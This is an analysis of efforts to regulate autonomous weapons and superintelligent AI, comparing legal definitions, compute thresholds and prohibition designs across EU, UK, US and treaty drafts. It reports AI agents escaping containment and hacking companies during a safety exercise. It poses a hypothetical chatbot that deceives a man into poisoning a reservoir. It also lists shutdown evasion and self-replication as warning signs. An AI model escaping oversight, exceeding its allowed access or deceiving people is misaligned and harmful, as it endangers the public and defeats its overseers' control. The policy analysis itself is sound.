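Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, that existing law was sufficient, and that autonomous weapons offered big advantages, including for compliance with humanitarian law. The United States and Israel also opposed binding rules. The Red Cross regretted that the conference had missed an opportunity. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the others. Stop Killer Robots wants similar bans, based on whether weapons can be "meaningfully controlled", and called the new mandate "watered-down". Nakamitsu told reporters that the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to the Turkish broadcaster Anews.

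### Why the parties did not agree to negotiate

The parties adopted a characterization by consensus in September but could not agree afterwards on whether to make rules binding, so the lack of a definition is a poor explanation for the outcome in November. Disagreement over the term did slow the first decade of talks. It may also return, because governments accepted the characterization when it placed no restrictions on them. If a future protocol restricted every weapon "capable of" attacking by itself, navies that depend on automatic guns would have good reason to demand an exclusion.

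The consensus rule explains more. By most accounts about 100 countries wanted binding rules, and under majority voting they would presumably have obtained their mandate. Human Rights Watch blames years of stalemate largely on states that "weaponized" the rule. But under the same convention and the same rule, states banned blinding lasers in 1995. They gave up little by accepting that protocol, because it covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and leaves armies their laser rangefinders and target designators.

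The talks run by consensus, so any state can block an agreement, and military interest best explains which states did. The leading opponents of a treaty are large arms producers, and Russia openly cites the weapons' advantages. But not every state with a military interest was opposed. Ukraine, which is fighting a war with drones, was among the countries that supported or would have allowed a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). France and Germany, both substantial arms exporters, also backed negotiations, possibly because they expected a two-tier treaty to leave them most of the weapons they want.

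Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the convention, through the General Assembly, which Stop Killer Robots has identified as a possible forum. Governments that wanted to ban landmines went outside the convention in the 1990s and had a treaty by 1997. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined the landmine treaty, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all neighbours of Russia, decided to withdraw from it.

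## Defining the system: "artificial intelligence" and "superintelligence"

The description of autonomous weapons that diplomats accepted in Geneva only had to cover machines that attack targets. A law on catastrophic uses of AI has to cover much more, including chatbots, programs that design molecules and groups of software agents that break into computers. Drafters usually define "AI system" broadly, then specify a more dangerous class within it. In several recent proposals that class is artificial superintelligence (ASI), which roughly means AI far more capable than people. The rest of the offence often narrows a loose definition of "AI system" enough to make it harmless, but defining "superintelligence" loosely can criminalise a company's existing product.

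### A thermostat, a spam filter and a frontier model

Article 3(1) of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and works out from its input how to produce outputs, which may be decisions, recommendations, predictions or content. The system may adapt after release but does not have to. A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, excludes systems that only follow rules people wrote.

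Britain has no such statute, but the campaign group ControlAI has drafted one. The May 2026 draft of its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* covers any system that can adapt its behaviour, in response to inputs or to changes around it, "in ways not fully specified in advance by its developers". This definition requires the ability to adapt, but it does not explicitly require the system to be a machine, although the word "developers" implies it.

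An old-fashioned thermostat meets neither definition. It reacts to an input, the temperature, but a person fixed the rule that switches the boiler on. A thermostat that learns when a family comes home probably meets both, because its makers wrote the learning method but not the heating schedule.

A spam filter that blocks messages containing certain words is also outside both definitions. Most modern filters instead learn from messages that people have labelled as spam, and the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 give such a filter as an example of an AI system. The British text is less clear about a filter that is trained once, installed and never updated. The filter treats different messages differently, and nobody specified how it should treat each one, but it is open to argument whether that counts as "adapting its behaviour" or just as having a behaviour.

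A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, easily meets the European definition. The British one requires a system to adapt to inputs, so a defence lawyer could argue that a model falls outside it because its weights usually stay fixed after release. That argument should fail, since a model changes how it answers in response to inputs such as a user's examples or corrections. ControlAI could remove the doubt by making adaptation optional, as the European text does.

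Other drafts are broader still. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from the office of Republican Rep. Obernolte, offers several alternative definitions that closely follow a 2018 American defence statute. One is a "set of techniques, including machine learning", which a person cannot switch on or possess. A draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book that argues for a worldwide halt, includes computational systems that perform tasks requiring "taking actions in physical, social or cyber domains". Read literally, this covers any digital thermostat, since it runs a program and turns on a boiler.

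A definition of "AI system" broad enough to include a thermostat matters only where a duty applies to AI systems in general, rather than to superintelligence. Section 13 of ControlAI's draft, for example, requires the Home Secretary to prescribe precautions for people who develop AI systems, and makes it an offence to ignore them without reasonable excuse. Those regulations could cover a small company that trains spam filters. The company's main protection is a clause that keeps the burden proportionate to the risk.

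### Three proposed bans on superintelligence

The most ambitious proposal is a treaty that four members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, set out in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of artificial superintelligence, potentially for decades. They concede that the political will does not yet exist, and no government has taken up the text.

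The paper introduces ASI as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". The treaty text on the book's website instead counts an AI as ASI if it outperforms people's thinking by enough that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". A system could meet either definition without meeting the other. For example, an AI that was bad at poetry would not meet the paper's definition, but it might still be able to kill everyone and so meet the treaty's.

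ControlAI, a non-profit organisation, wrote the British bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. Under section 3 of the May draft, an AI system is an ASI system if it can seriously damage British national security through its capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the following human authorities as they do their work: the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

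Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* and Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), both written for lawyers, quote the same definition from the bill as introduced, but with "capability" instead of "capabilities". The change should make no legal difference, because in British statutes the singular normally includes the plural.

Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, a kind that rarely becomes law without the government's support. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it, but the government said a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government did not rule out narrower measures on national security risks, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. The Commons scheduled the second reading, the first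 full debate on the bill, for 13 November 2026. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described the bill as unlikely to get much further.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the American proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 3 September 2026, before releasing its full text, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two alternative definitions of superintelligence. The first covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems able to plan and execute "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the American government.

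Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House a day later. The first definition seems to have become stricter than it was in the summary. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill covers AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a Hong Kong report on the draft, and ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* also describe systems superior to humans in most domains. All three reports use "surpass" or its equivalent where the summary had "match or exceed", and "most" where it had "a broad range", but they are journalists' paraphrases, and a court would need the exact words.

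Both bills went to committee. Their prospects improved somewhat in November, when Democrats won majorities in both chambers and Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original House sponsor, called for a ban on superintelligence on the new Congress's first day. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is too few to end a filibuster alone, and far too few to override a veto from President Trump, whose executive order on AI rules out compulsory licences before a model's release.

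### Testing for superintelligence before it exists

All three proposals ban development as well as use, so a company has to know at the planning stage whether the resulting system would be illegal. Scher and colleagues say the field has no reliable way to predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities. A developer could therefore read any of these definitions carefully and still not know whether its next model will be prohibited.

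A system's ability to destroy humanity is the hardest of the three to test. Researchers can measure some of the skills it would need, such as breaking into computers or advising on pathogens, and they can ask experts to judge its plans. But the definition also requires that the system could carry out its plan successfully, which nobody can test directly. Two honest experts might disagree about whether it would succeed, even after seeing the same test results.

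The treaty avoids this problem with a presumption. Under Article II, development that exceeds the treaty's computing limits without approval from the treaty's authority "shall be assumed" to have the aim of creating ASI. An inspector therefore only has to check whether the project had approval and how much computing it used, not decide whether a system could kill everyone. The definition of ASI explains the treaty's purpose, but the numerical limits determine what is forbidden, so a legislator who copied only the definition into a criminal code would leave out the operative rule.

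The British definition is easier to test, at least in part. A government could test whether a model can attack a copy of a police network. A company could not, because it has no lawful access to police or intelligence systems. Under section 25 of the May draft, inspectors may test a company's model, but they may forbid the company to watch the tests or keep the detailed results, and the Home Secretary may disclose only general conclusions. This secrecy protects against developers training their models to pass the tests. It also means that a company could remain unsure how close its model was to the threshold for an offence punishable by life imprisonment.

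The result of such a test would also depend on Britain's defences. If the police leave their servers unpatched for a year, a model that could not break into them in January may be able to in December. It would then count as an ASI system even though nobody had changed it. A treaty that adopted this wording would have to specify whose police and whose army it meant, and the same model might be legal in France but count as superintelligent in a country with weak computer security.

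Comparison with human performance is the most testable of the three, because examiners have measured people for centuries and AI developers already run their models through professional exams and benchmarks. But the definition has to specify which people and which tasks to use. A model may write better code than the average adult, who cannot program, and worse code than the best engineers. The American summary did not specify whether the comparison was with an average person, a trained professional or a leading expert, and it did not list the domains. A drafter could fix both omissions, for example by requiring a model to outscore the median qualified professional in a stated number of occupations. Developers could then test a finished model, but still not a planned one.

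### Models already on sale

The ban, as worded in the American summary, may already have covered products that millions of people use. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 passed a simulated American bar exam, and it could also translate, write software and answer medical exam questions. It matched or exceeded the average adult across what many people would call a broad range of tasks. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and the models on sale in 2026 are better still.

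The defence would reply that current models still fail at things people find easy, and that "human cognitive performance" includes learning a job over months or managing a long project. The bill's structure would also give it a good argument. Besides banning ASI, the bill pauses development of "advanced" AI until a new federal department has written safety rules. During the pause, companies may not train or modify covered systems, or deploy unreleased ones, so models already on the market can apparently stay. That would make little sense if those models were superintelligent and therefore permanently illegal. The sponsors presumably meant something beyond current products, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes ASI as theoretical and unlike today's chatbots.

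The wording reported from the introduced bill is safer in this respect, because surpassing humans in most fields is harder than matching them in many. The definition still needs a list of fields and a human standard for comparison. This looseness matters because, according to HK01, the bill forbids possessing or funding ASI as well as building it. Under the sponsors' summary, the new department would also supervise its destruction. A separate part of the bill restricts systems with listed warning signs, such as the ability to evade a shutdown, and could cover current models even if the definition of ASI does not.

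The British definition raises a different problem, because it does not require the system to be especially intelligent or to act by itself. When Sobel introduced his bill, he described superintelligence as "an entity in its own right", able to improve and copy itself and to resist attempts to shut it down, but section 3 includes none of those features. Software qualifies if it can seriously damage national security by overcoming the authorities, and the section leaves open whether a human is directing it.

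Suppose a British arms company develops software to control a large swarm of attack drones. If the software works well, it can neutralise an army, possibly including the British army, and in the wrong hands it could seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom. It would then count as an ASI system under the draft, and developing it would be a crime, even if it could not hold a conversation. The relevant part of the draft also binds the Crown, so the Ministry of Defence would have no automatic exemption. ControlAI is very unlikely to have intended to ban part of the country's defence industry.

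Cyberattacks are a closer case. Axios reported that in July 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face. According to Mondaq, Anthropic found that its own models had compromised the infrastructure of three organisations. Neither account names a British public authority as a victim. A prosecutor could nevertheless argue that a model able to do this to a technology company could also "circumvent" a government department. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the model could cause serious damage to national security, which the known incidents do not establish. The argument would probably not secure a conviction, though it is strong enough to worry a company's lawyers.

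The drafters could fix much of this by adding a word such as "independently" to Section 3. The bill already requires that a system can act "independently" for the warning-sign capabilities it lists elsewhere, and it defines the term to exclude cases where a person meaningfully directs the important steps. An earlier amendment that ControlAI supported included a similar condition. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it defined superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". "Upend international stability" would be very hard to prove in court, but "autonomously" would exclude tools that obey their operators.

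The treaty's definition probably covers no AI system on sale in 2026, since nobody has shown that any current model could destroy humanity. It is therefore the narrowest of the three definitions as well as the least testable, which is why the treaty relies on numbers.

### Counting operations instead

A compute threshold triggers legal rules when the computation used to train a model, or the size of a group of chips, reaches a set level. Developers book chips and estimate costs before a training run, so they know roughly how much computation it will need. They can therefore use a threshold to determine in advance whether the run is legal, which they cannot do with any definition of superintelligence.

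The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. For a language model, engineers estimate the total with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words in its training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters.

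The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters for each token. The formula gives 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek then trained V3 further to make its better-known model R1, whose training Scher and colleagues put at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

The calculation is easy to get wrong because V3 contains 671 billion parameters but uses only a fraction of them for any one token. A regulator who put the full figure into the formula would get about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, eighteen times too many. A statute should therefore refer to the operations that the computer actually performs. The draft treaty does this, and it also accounts for precision, because chips can work faster with less exact numbers. It counts either the total operations or their equivalent at a standard 16-bit precision, whichever is higher,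 so a developer cannot reduce the count by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

Scher and colleagues propose two limits on training. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations, which they call the Strict Threshold, would be illegal. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would require approval and monitoring. They would also prohibit any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 processors outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

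The American bill's pause applies to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ is presumed dangerous enough to need extra testing and reporting, though its provider can contest this. California's 2025 frontier-model law applies from 10²⁶ operations. The table shows how long 16 H100s would take to perform each number of operations, assuming each chip performs 990 trillion operations a second and does useful work half the time.

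| Operations | What the figure marks | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Approval needed under the agreement of Scher and colleagues | 2 weeks |
| 10²⁴ | Training banned under the same agreement | 4 years |
| 3.3 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-V3, by the formula above | 13 years |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B | 20 years |
| 10²⁵ | American bill's pause; EU presumption | 40 years |
| 10²⁶ | California's frontier law | 400 years |

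The scale of DeepSeek-V3's training is more than three times the treaty's limit but only about a third of the American limit. Training it would therefore be a serious breach of the treaty but would not be covered by the American text. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, so they set their limit low.

The cap on chips is also difficult to apply in borderline cases. The treaty text counts chips as one cluster if they are "physically co-located", have fast connections between them, or work on a task together. Its example of a forbidden cluster is three servers in the same building, each with eight H100s. A university would apparently be in breach if three departments each bought one such server without consulting one another.

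ControlAI's draft sets no numerical threshold. It requires the Home Secretary to designate compute as a resource for monitoring, and the designated suppliers must record who uses it, how much they use and, where the supplier knows, for what purpose. These records help investigators, but developers have only the definition of ASI and the rules on warning signs from which to work out what is criminal.

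Any numerical limit will catch people who did nothing dangerous. A company that trained a copy of DeepSeek-V3 tomorrow would break the treaty's ban without creating a superintelligence. Criminal law already tolerates this for some offences. English law makes it an offence to drive while unfit through drink, and a separate offence to drive with more than 80 milligrams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood. A driver over the limit is guilty even if he was driving well. Parliament accepted some unfairness in exchange for a rule that drivers can understand and police can enforce by measuring alcohol levels.

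### Better algorithms and the shrinking threshold

The comparison with alcohol fails in one important way. People's bodies respond to alcohol much as they did when Parliament set the limit, but AI developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year.

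At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take a ninth as many in two years and a hundredth as many, or 10²², in a little over four. A developer could then train it without asking anyone's permission. The limit on chips would weaken in the same way. Sixteen H100s need four years to reach the Strict Threshold today. After two years of progress, they could produce an equally capable model in about five months, and after four years, in just over two weeks.

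The estimate is an average of past progress and may not hold for small training runs or future methods. It could also be too low. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, by itself cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven, equal to almost two years of average progress. A similar invention could make a threshold obsolete before officials noticed.

Legislators can respond by lowering the threshold. The American bill would have the new department's secretary adjust it every year, which is workable as long as developers can find out which threshold applies when they begin training. But a threshold that falls by two-thirds each year would soon cover computers that ordinary people own. Scher and colleagues expect that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

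The paper proposes restricting research that makes training more efficient. This would protect the threshold better than annual revisions, but it would criminalise some ordinary mathematics and computer science. It would also require a definition of forbidden research, which is harder to write than a limit on operations. The paper calls such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea, and defends them only as necessary to prevent ASI. Someone who thinks the danger is smaller or more distant has little reason to accept them.

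Training thresholds have two further gaps that matter for a law on catastrophic use. First, a small specialised program can be dangerous while falling far below every figure in the table. The drug-discovery software that proposed the nerve agent VX, for example, ran on a company's own server. Second, the thresholds do not cover the use of models that already exist, so a person who used one to help kill thousands of people would not breach them. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model with that capability exists, governments would have to control its use as well.

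A threshold therefore works well for defining who must apply for a licence, report a training run or stop it, but poorly for defining the misuse of a finished system. That offence need not mention superintelligence, and a broad definition of "AI system" is probably enough if the law defines the forbidden act and the harm precisely.

### One dialogue, two names

Any treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose would depend on the United States and China, which have not settled on a term for the technology it would cover. After President Trump met President Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to the term. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", although China also said it valued the American use of "Super Intelligence".

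The difference in terms may be only a matter of presentation, but it could also mean that the two governments arrive expecting to discuss different things. A negotiation about superintelligence could exclude every product on the market, while one about AI could cover all of them.

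## Defining the forbidden use

After deciding which systems a law covers, drafters have to decide what to forbid. They can ban what a person does with an AI system, what the system does, or what it is able to do. The choice determines who stands trial and how early the authorities can act.

### One red line written three ways

Nearly every list of red lines includes help with biological weapons. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gives the example of banning "the deployment of AI systems that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction". The campaign lists this under AI behaviours, which it explains as "what the AI systems can do". A legislator would have to separate three things in this wording: the company's act of deploying the system, the system's act of facilitating weapons development, and the ability suggested by "can do", which nobody may ever have used.

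A use ban might make it an offence to use an AI system to develop or produce a biological weapon. The offender is the user, and the prosecution needs evidence of what he was trying to make.

A behaviour ban might make a provider guilty if its system gives a user instructions that would substantially help someone make a biological weapon. The provider becomes liable when the system produces the instructions, whatever the user does with them.

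Under a capability ban, a company might commit an offence by releasing a system that can give such instructions, even if nobody asks for them. The table shows who could be liable under each version.

| What happens | Use ban | Behaviour ban | Capability ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man asks for help, gets it and makes a weapon | The man | The provider | The company that released the system |
| He asks and the system refuses | At most the man, for an attempt | Nobody | The company, if the system could have helped |
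| A vaccine researcher gets the same instructions | Nobody | The provider, unless the law makes an exception | The company |
| Nobody ever asks | Nobody | Nobody | The company |

A ban on AI behaviour is hard to apply to vaccine researchers. The World Economic Forum article on red lines acknowledges that "advising on weapons of mass destruction" is difficult to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. The same paragraph on growing viruses may be useless to a novice, routine for a virologist and the missing information for a half-trained poisoner, and the system usually cannot tell which of them is asking.

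A capability ban avoids that problem, but the word "able" creates a worse one. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model may contain dangerous knowledge that users can't easily extract. If a court ignores the refusals, the ban covers any model that contains enough knowledge of virology, including one built for a hospital. If the court considers the refusals, the result depends on how hard testers try to get around them. Drafters should therefore specify whether testers must examine a system with or without its safeguards. For a chatbot that runs on the company's own computers, they could test the version customers receive, with safeguards in place. For a model that anyone can download, testers should probably remove the safeguards first, since a user can do the same.

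### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act is the best-known enacted list of banned practices. Its original eight entries have applied since 2 February 2025. They include social scoring, scraping photographs from the internet to build facial-recognition databases, and inferring employees' emotions at work. A company that breaks one of the bans risks an administrative fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

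None of the eight prohibitions in Article 5 of the EU AI Act deals with weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The Act instead requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce those risks. Article 5 is still useful to drafters because it shows how legislators turned a vague worry into a list of elements. Most of the prohibitions cover placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, so one sentence can apply to both the company that sells a system and the customer who uses it.

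The manipulation ban, Article 5(1)(a), is the closest in subject to the red lines. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes its opening, which covers a system that deploys "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Persuasion by other means is lawful. The technique must also have "the objective, or the effect" of "materially distorting" someone's behaviour, so a regulator can prove either its purpose or its effect.

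To count as "materially distorting" under the Act, a technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so cause them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. This wording is awkward because even a case that rests on the objective alone seems to require a decision that somebody actually took. The regulator also has to show what the person would have done without the manipulation.

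Finally, the decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm" to the manipulated person, another person or a group. The Act does not define "significant".

Suppose a companion chatbot convinces a lonely man that it is a human prisoner and that poisoning a reservoir will free it. The ban applies because the technique is deceptive, the man would not otherwise have decided to poison the reservoir, and the likely harm is clearly significant. The ban would not apply if he had already decided to poison the reservoir and a second chatbot truthfully answered his questions about toxins, although the second chatbot may be the more dangerous one.

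### What the 2025 guidelines added

The European Commission announced its guidelines on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). The guidelines are not binding, and according to DLA Piper (2025), the Commission had approved the draft but not formally adopted it, and wanted it to promote consistent enforcement across the Union.

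The guidelines interpret "materially distorting" by reference to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which uses almost the same phrase to protect consumers. This was probably the most useful thing the Commission could have done, because courts have spent some twenty years deciding when a sales practice distorts a consumer's choice, and lawyers advising AI companies can consult those judgments.

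Under the guidelines, physical, psychological, financial and economic harm are all relevant. To decide whether harm is significant, a regulator should consider how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and how long it lasts or whether it can be reversed. A company can use these factors to assess harm, but they don't define how much harm is significant. This matters a good deal for an app that persuades thousands of people to overspend slightly, though hardly at all for the poisoned reservoir.

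The guidelines don't take "purposefully" to require human intent, though the word seems to. A system can qualify even if nobody meant it to manipulate people, for example because it learned the tactic from its training data. The guidelines also say that providers should not release systems, including general-purpose ones, that are reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way, and should build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse. The ban on manipulative techniques is therefore also partly a duty to design systems carefully.

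Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* describes the manipulation ban as complementary to Article 5(1)(b), which covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Article 5(1)(b) has the same tests of distortion and harm but does not require a hidden or deceptive technique, so it might cover the lonely man's case if his loneliness came from, say, a disability.

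### The bans that apply from December 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act in July 2026. One concerns realistic intimate images of identifiable people who have not consented, and the other child sexual abuse material. Both apply from 2 December 2026.

Both are closer to a behaviour or capability ban than anything in the original list. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that they cover systems designed to produce such images, as well as systems from which such images are reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, if those systems lack "reasonable, proportionate and effective safeguards". A general-purpose image generator could therefore be illegal even if its maker never intended that use. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* also notes that the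 prohibition extends beyond purpose-built "nudifier" apps to general-purpose providers.

The Commission had not proposed any of this in November 2025. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council, which represents the member states, introduced a ban in March 2026, and the European Parliament backed an equivalent one. The final text describes what triggers the ban in more detail than either version. For example, altering an existing picture does not count as manipulation if the change neither exposes more of the person's intimate parts nor alters the nature of any sexual activity shown.

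A drafter could copy this structure for biological weapons. The offence would be releasing a system that gives usable weapons instructions, where such instructions are foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The reproducibility requirement would protect a company whose model gave one bad answer after weeks of trickery. The precautions test would exempt the hospital's virology model, provided the hospital controlled who could use it.

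A ban on AI-generated instructions for making dangerous viruses, modeled on a ban on AI-generated intimate images, would be harder to enforce than the image ban. An official can recognize an intimate image by looking at it, but she would need a virologist's opinion to find out whether laboratory instructions work, and perhaps an experiment that no government should allow.

### What twenty jurisdictions prohibit

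The European bans are unusual. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, looked for rules on general-purpose AI in the European Union and in nineteen countries and territories, including Kenya and Japan. They chose places that matter in AI governance but host no developer of the most advanced models, which excluded the United States and China. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers read the official texts of statutes, guidance, strategies and bills. When a complete search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a result.

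One study found 127 prohibitions, of which 90 forbid a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. An outcome here means a specified harmful result, regardless of the design or intention behind it. Only one prohibition concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capability.

The capability bans are also weak. Only about five of the 24 in the sample are in binding law, compared with roughly half of the use bans. The United Arab Emirates has ten and Australia has six, and much of what both countries have written on the subject is guidance. No prohibition in the dataset specifies how capable a system must be before the ban applies. Schwab and colleagues argue that the emphasis on uses fits poorly with the campaign for red lines, which focuses largely on capabilities.

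Provisions on loss of control, for example, differ widely in wording and share no threshold or trigger that a negotiator could use as common language. Emirati ethics texts rule out systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people. New South Wales asks for limits on self-replication and a switch that stops the system at once. India's guidelines call for a human to approve critical actions, and the EU's code of practice includes a commitment not to proceed when the risk is unacceptable.

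Fifty-six percent of the prohibitions don't specify who would detect a breach. This omission is most common among absolute bans, where 27 of 39 name no means of detection.

Schwab and colleagues counted one weapons ban, but they left out defence and national security rules, along with most laws that do not mention AI. A country that punishes growing anthrax with life imprisonment would still score zero on their measure. The paper is a working draft, and they accept that a better-resourced search might find some of the laws they recorded as absent. Their findings support the claim that these jurisdictions have almost no AI-specific law on mass-casualty weapons, but do not show that using AI to make such a weapon is legal there.

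### The capabilities listed in the British bill

ControlAI's draft bill on superintelligence is a rare attempt to write capabilities into criminal law. Section 5 lists "precursor skills" that serve as warning signs: attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as biological weapons.

The bill targets people who improve these skills in a system, rather than making it a crime for a system to have them. Under section 7, activities "designed to produce a material improvement" in a skill count as facilitating the development of superintelligence, which carries up to life imprisonment. An improvement is material under section 13 if an expert would consider it a meaningful increase in the system's capacity. The scope of the offence therefore depends heavily on the definitions in section 5, some of which are extremely broad.

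The financial skill is the ability to obtain or direct assets, credit or revenue "sufficient to acquire infrastructure, services, personnel or other resources". The definition sets no minimum sum and doesn't require dishonesty, so a trading program that earns enough to rent a server would qualify. The technology skill includes the ability to "procure" vehicles capable of causing physical harm, and any vehicle can cause physical harm. Because the definition first requires that the technologies present a substantial risk to public safety, a court could probably exclude a shopping assistant that buys someone a van, but the drafters should exclude such cases explicitly.

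The system must have each skill "independently", with no person meaningfully directing the material steps. Under section 5(4), a person does not count as directing those steps if their involvement is nominal, or if they only provide resources, access or "execution at the direction of the system".

If a novice who wants a biological weapon follows a chatbot's instructions line by line, the chatbot would probably count as acting independently, because it designed every step and he chose only the goal. If an experienced virologist plans the work herself and asks the same chatbot to check her calculations, her case would not show an independent skill, because she controls the material steps. This is true even if her weapon is far more likely to work. Excluding her case is defensible in a bill about systems that could escape human control, but it would be a serious gap in a law against catastrophic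 use.

The manipulation skill is wider than the European ban in one respect. It includes the ability to "persuade" as well as to manipulate or deceive, so an honest argument can count. The resulting action must be one that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm, or one that is materially contrary to public safety, public health or national security. The ability must also not be "materially limited by the nature of the action to be undertaken". This phrase is obscure, but the drafters apparently had in mind systems that could talk people into almost anything.

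A free-speech exception excludes from "actions" any expression, opinion or other conduct by the persuaded person that Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects. The exception does not cover what the AI system itself says. If a chatbot persuades people to publish angry articles about the army, Article 10 normally protects those articles, so the ability to prompt them does not count. If it persuades people to refuse a vaccine, the exception probably doesn't apply, because refusing medical treatment falls under the right to private life in Article 8.

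Testers would struggle to apply this standard. Article 10 lets states restrict expression where necessary in a democratic society, for instance for national security or public safety, and judges decide case by case what is necessary. An engineer checking whether her model has become better at manipulation would have to predict how a court would treat speech that does not yet exist. A simpler definition would list the actions that count, such as suicide, violence or sabotage, and leave out opinion.

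### Uplift as a legal test

A ban on AI "help" with weapons must specify how much help is too much, because encyclopaedias and university courses help too. Most proposals use uplift, meaning the help an AI gives beyond what such sources already provide. But Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on testing and verifying AI, and only two of them mention tests of uplift.

Uplift is a comparison, so a statute has to specify what testers should compare the system with. If the baseline is a person with an internet connection, each new model would raise it for the next, because search engines now contain AI. A company could then argue that its model provides no uplift because a competitor's is equally dangerous. OpenAI's safety framework of 2025 avoids this by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021. California's frontier-model law of the same year instead disregards information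 that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the large general-purpose kind that underlies chatbots.

The law also has to specify who receives the help. A model might give a novice too little help to succeed while saving a trained microbiologist six months. OpenAI's threshold for its "High" level of biological risk refers to novices with a basic technical background. That seems reasonable for a company worried about large numbers of users, although the few attackers who have come close to mass casualties with biological agents tended to have training.

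The increase in the chance of success can be measured as a ratio or a difference. If a model raises the chance from 0.1% to 0.3%, it has tripled the chance but added only 0.2 percentage points. The prosecution and the defence would each quote the measure that helped their case.

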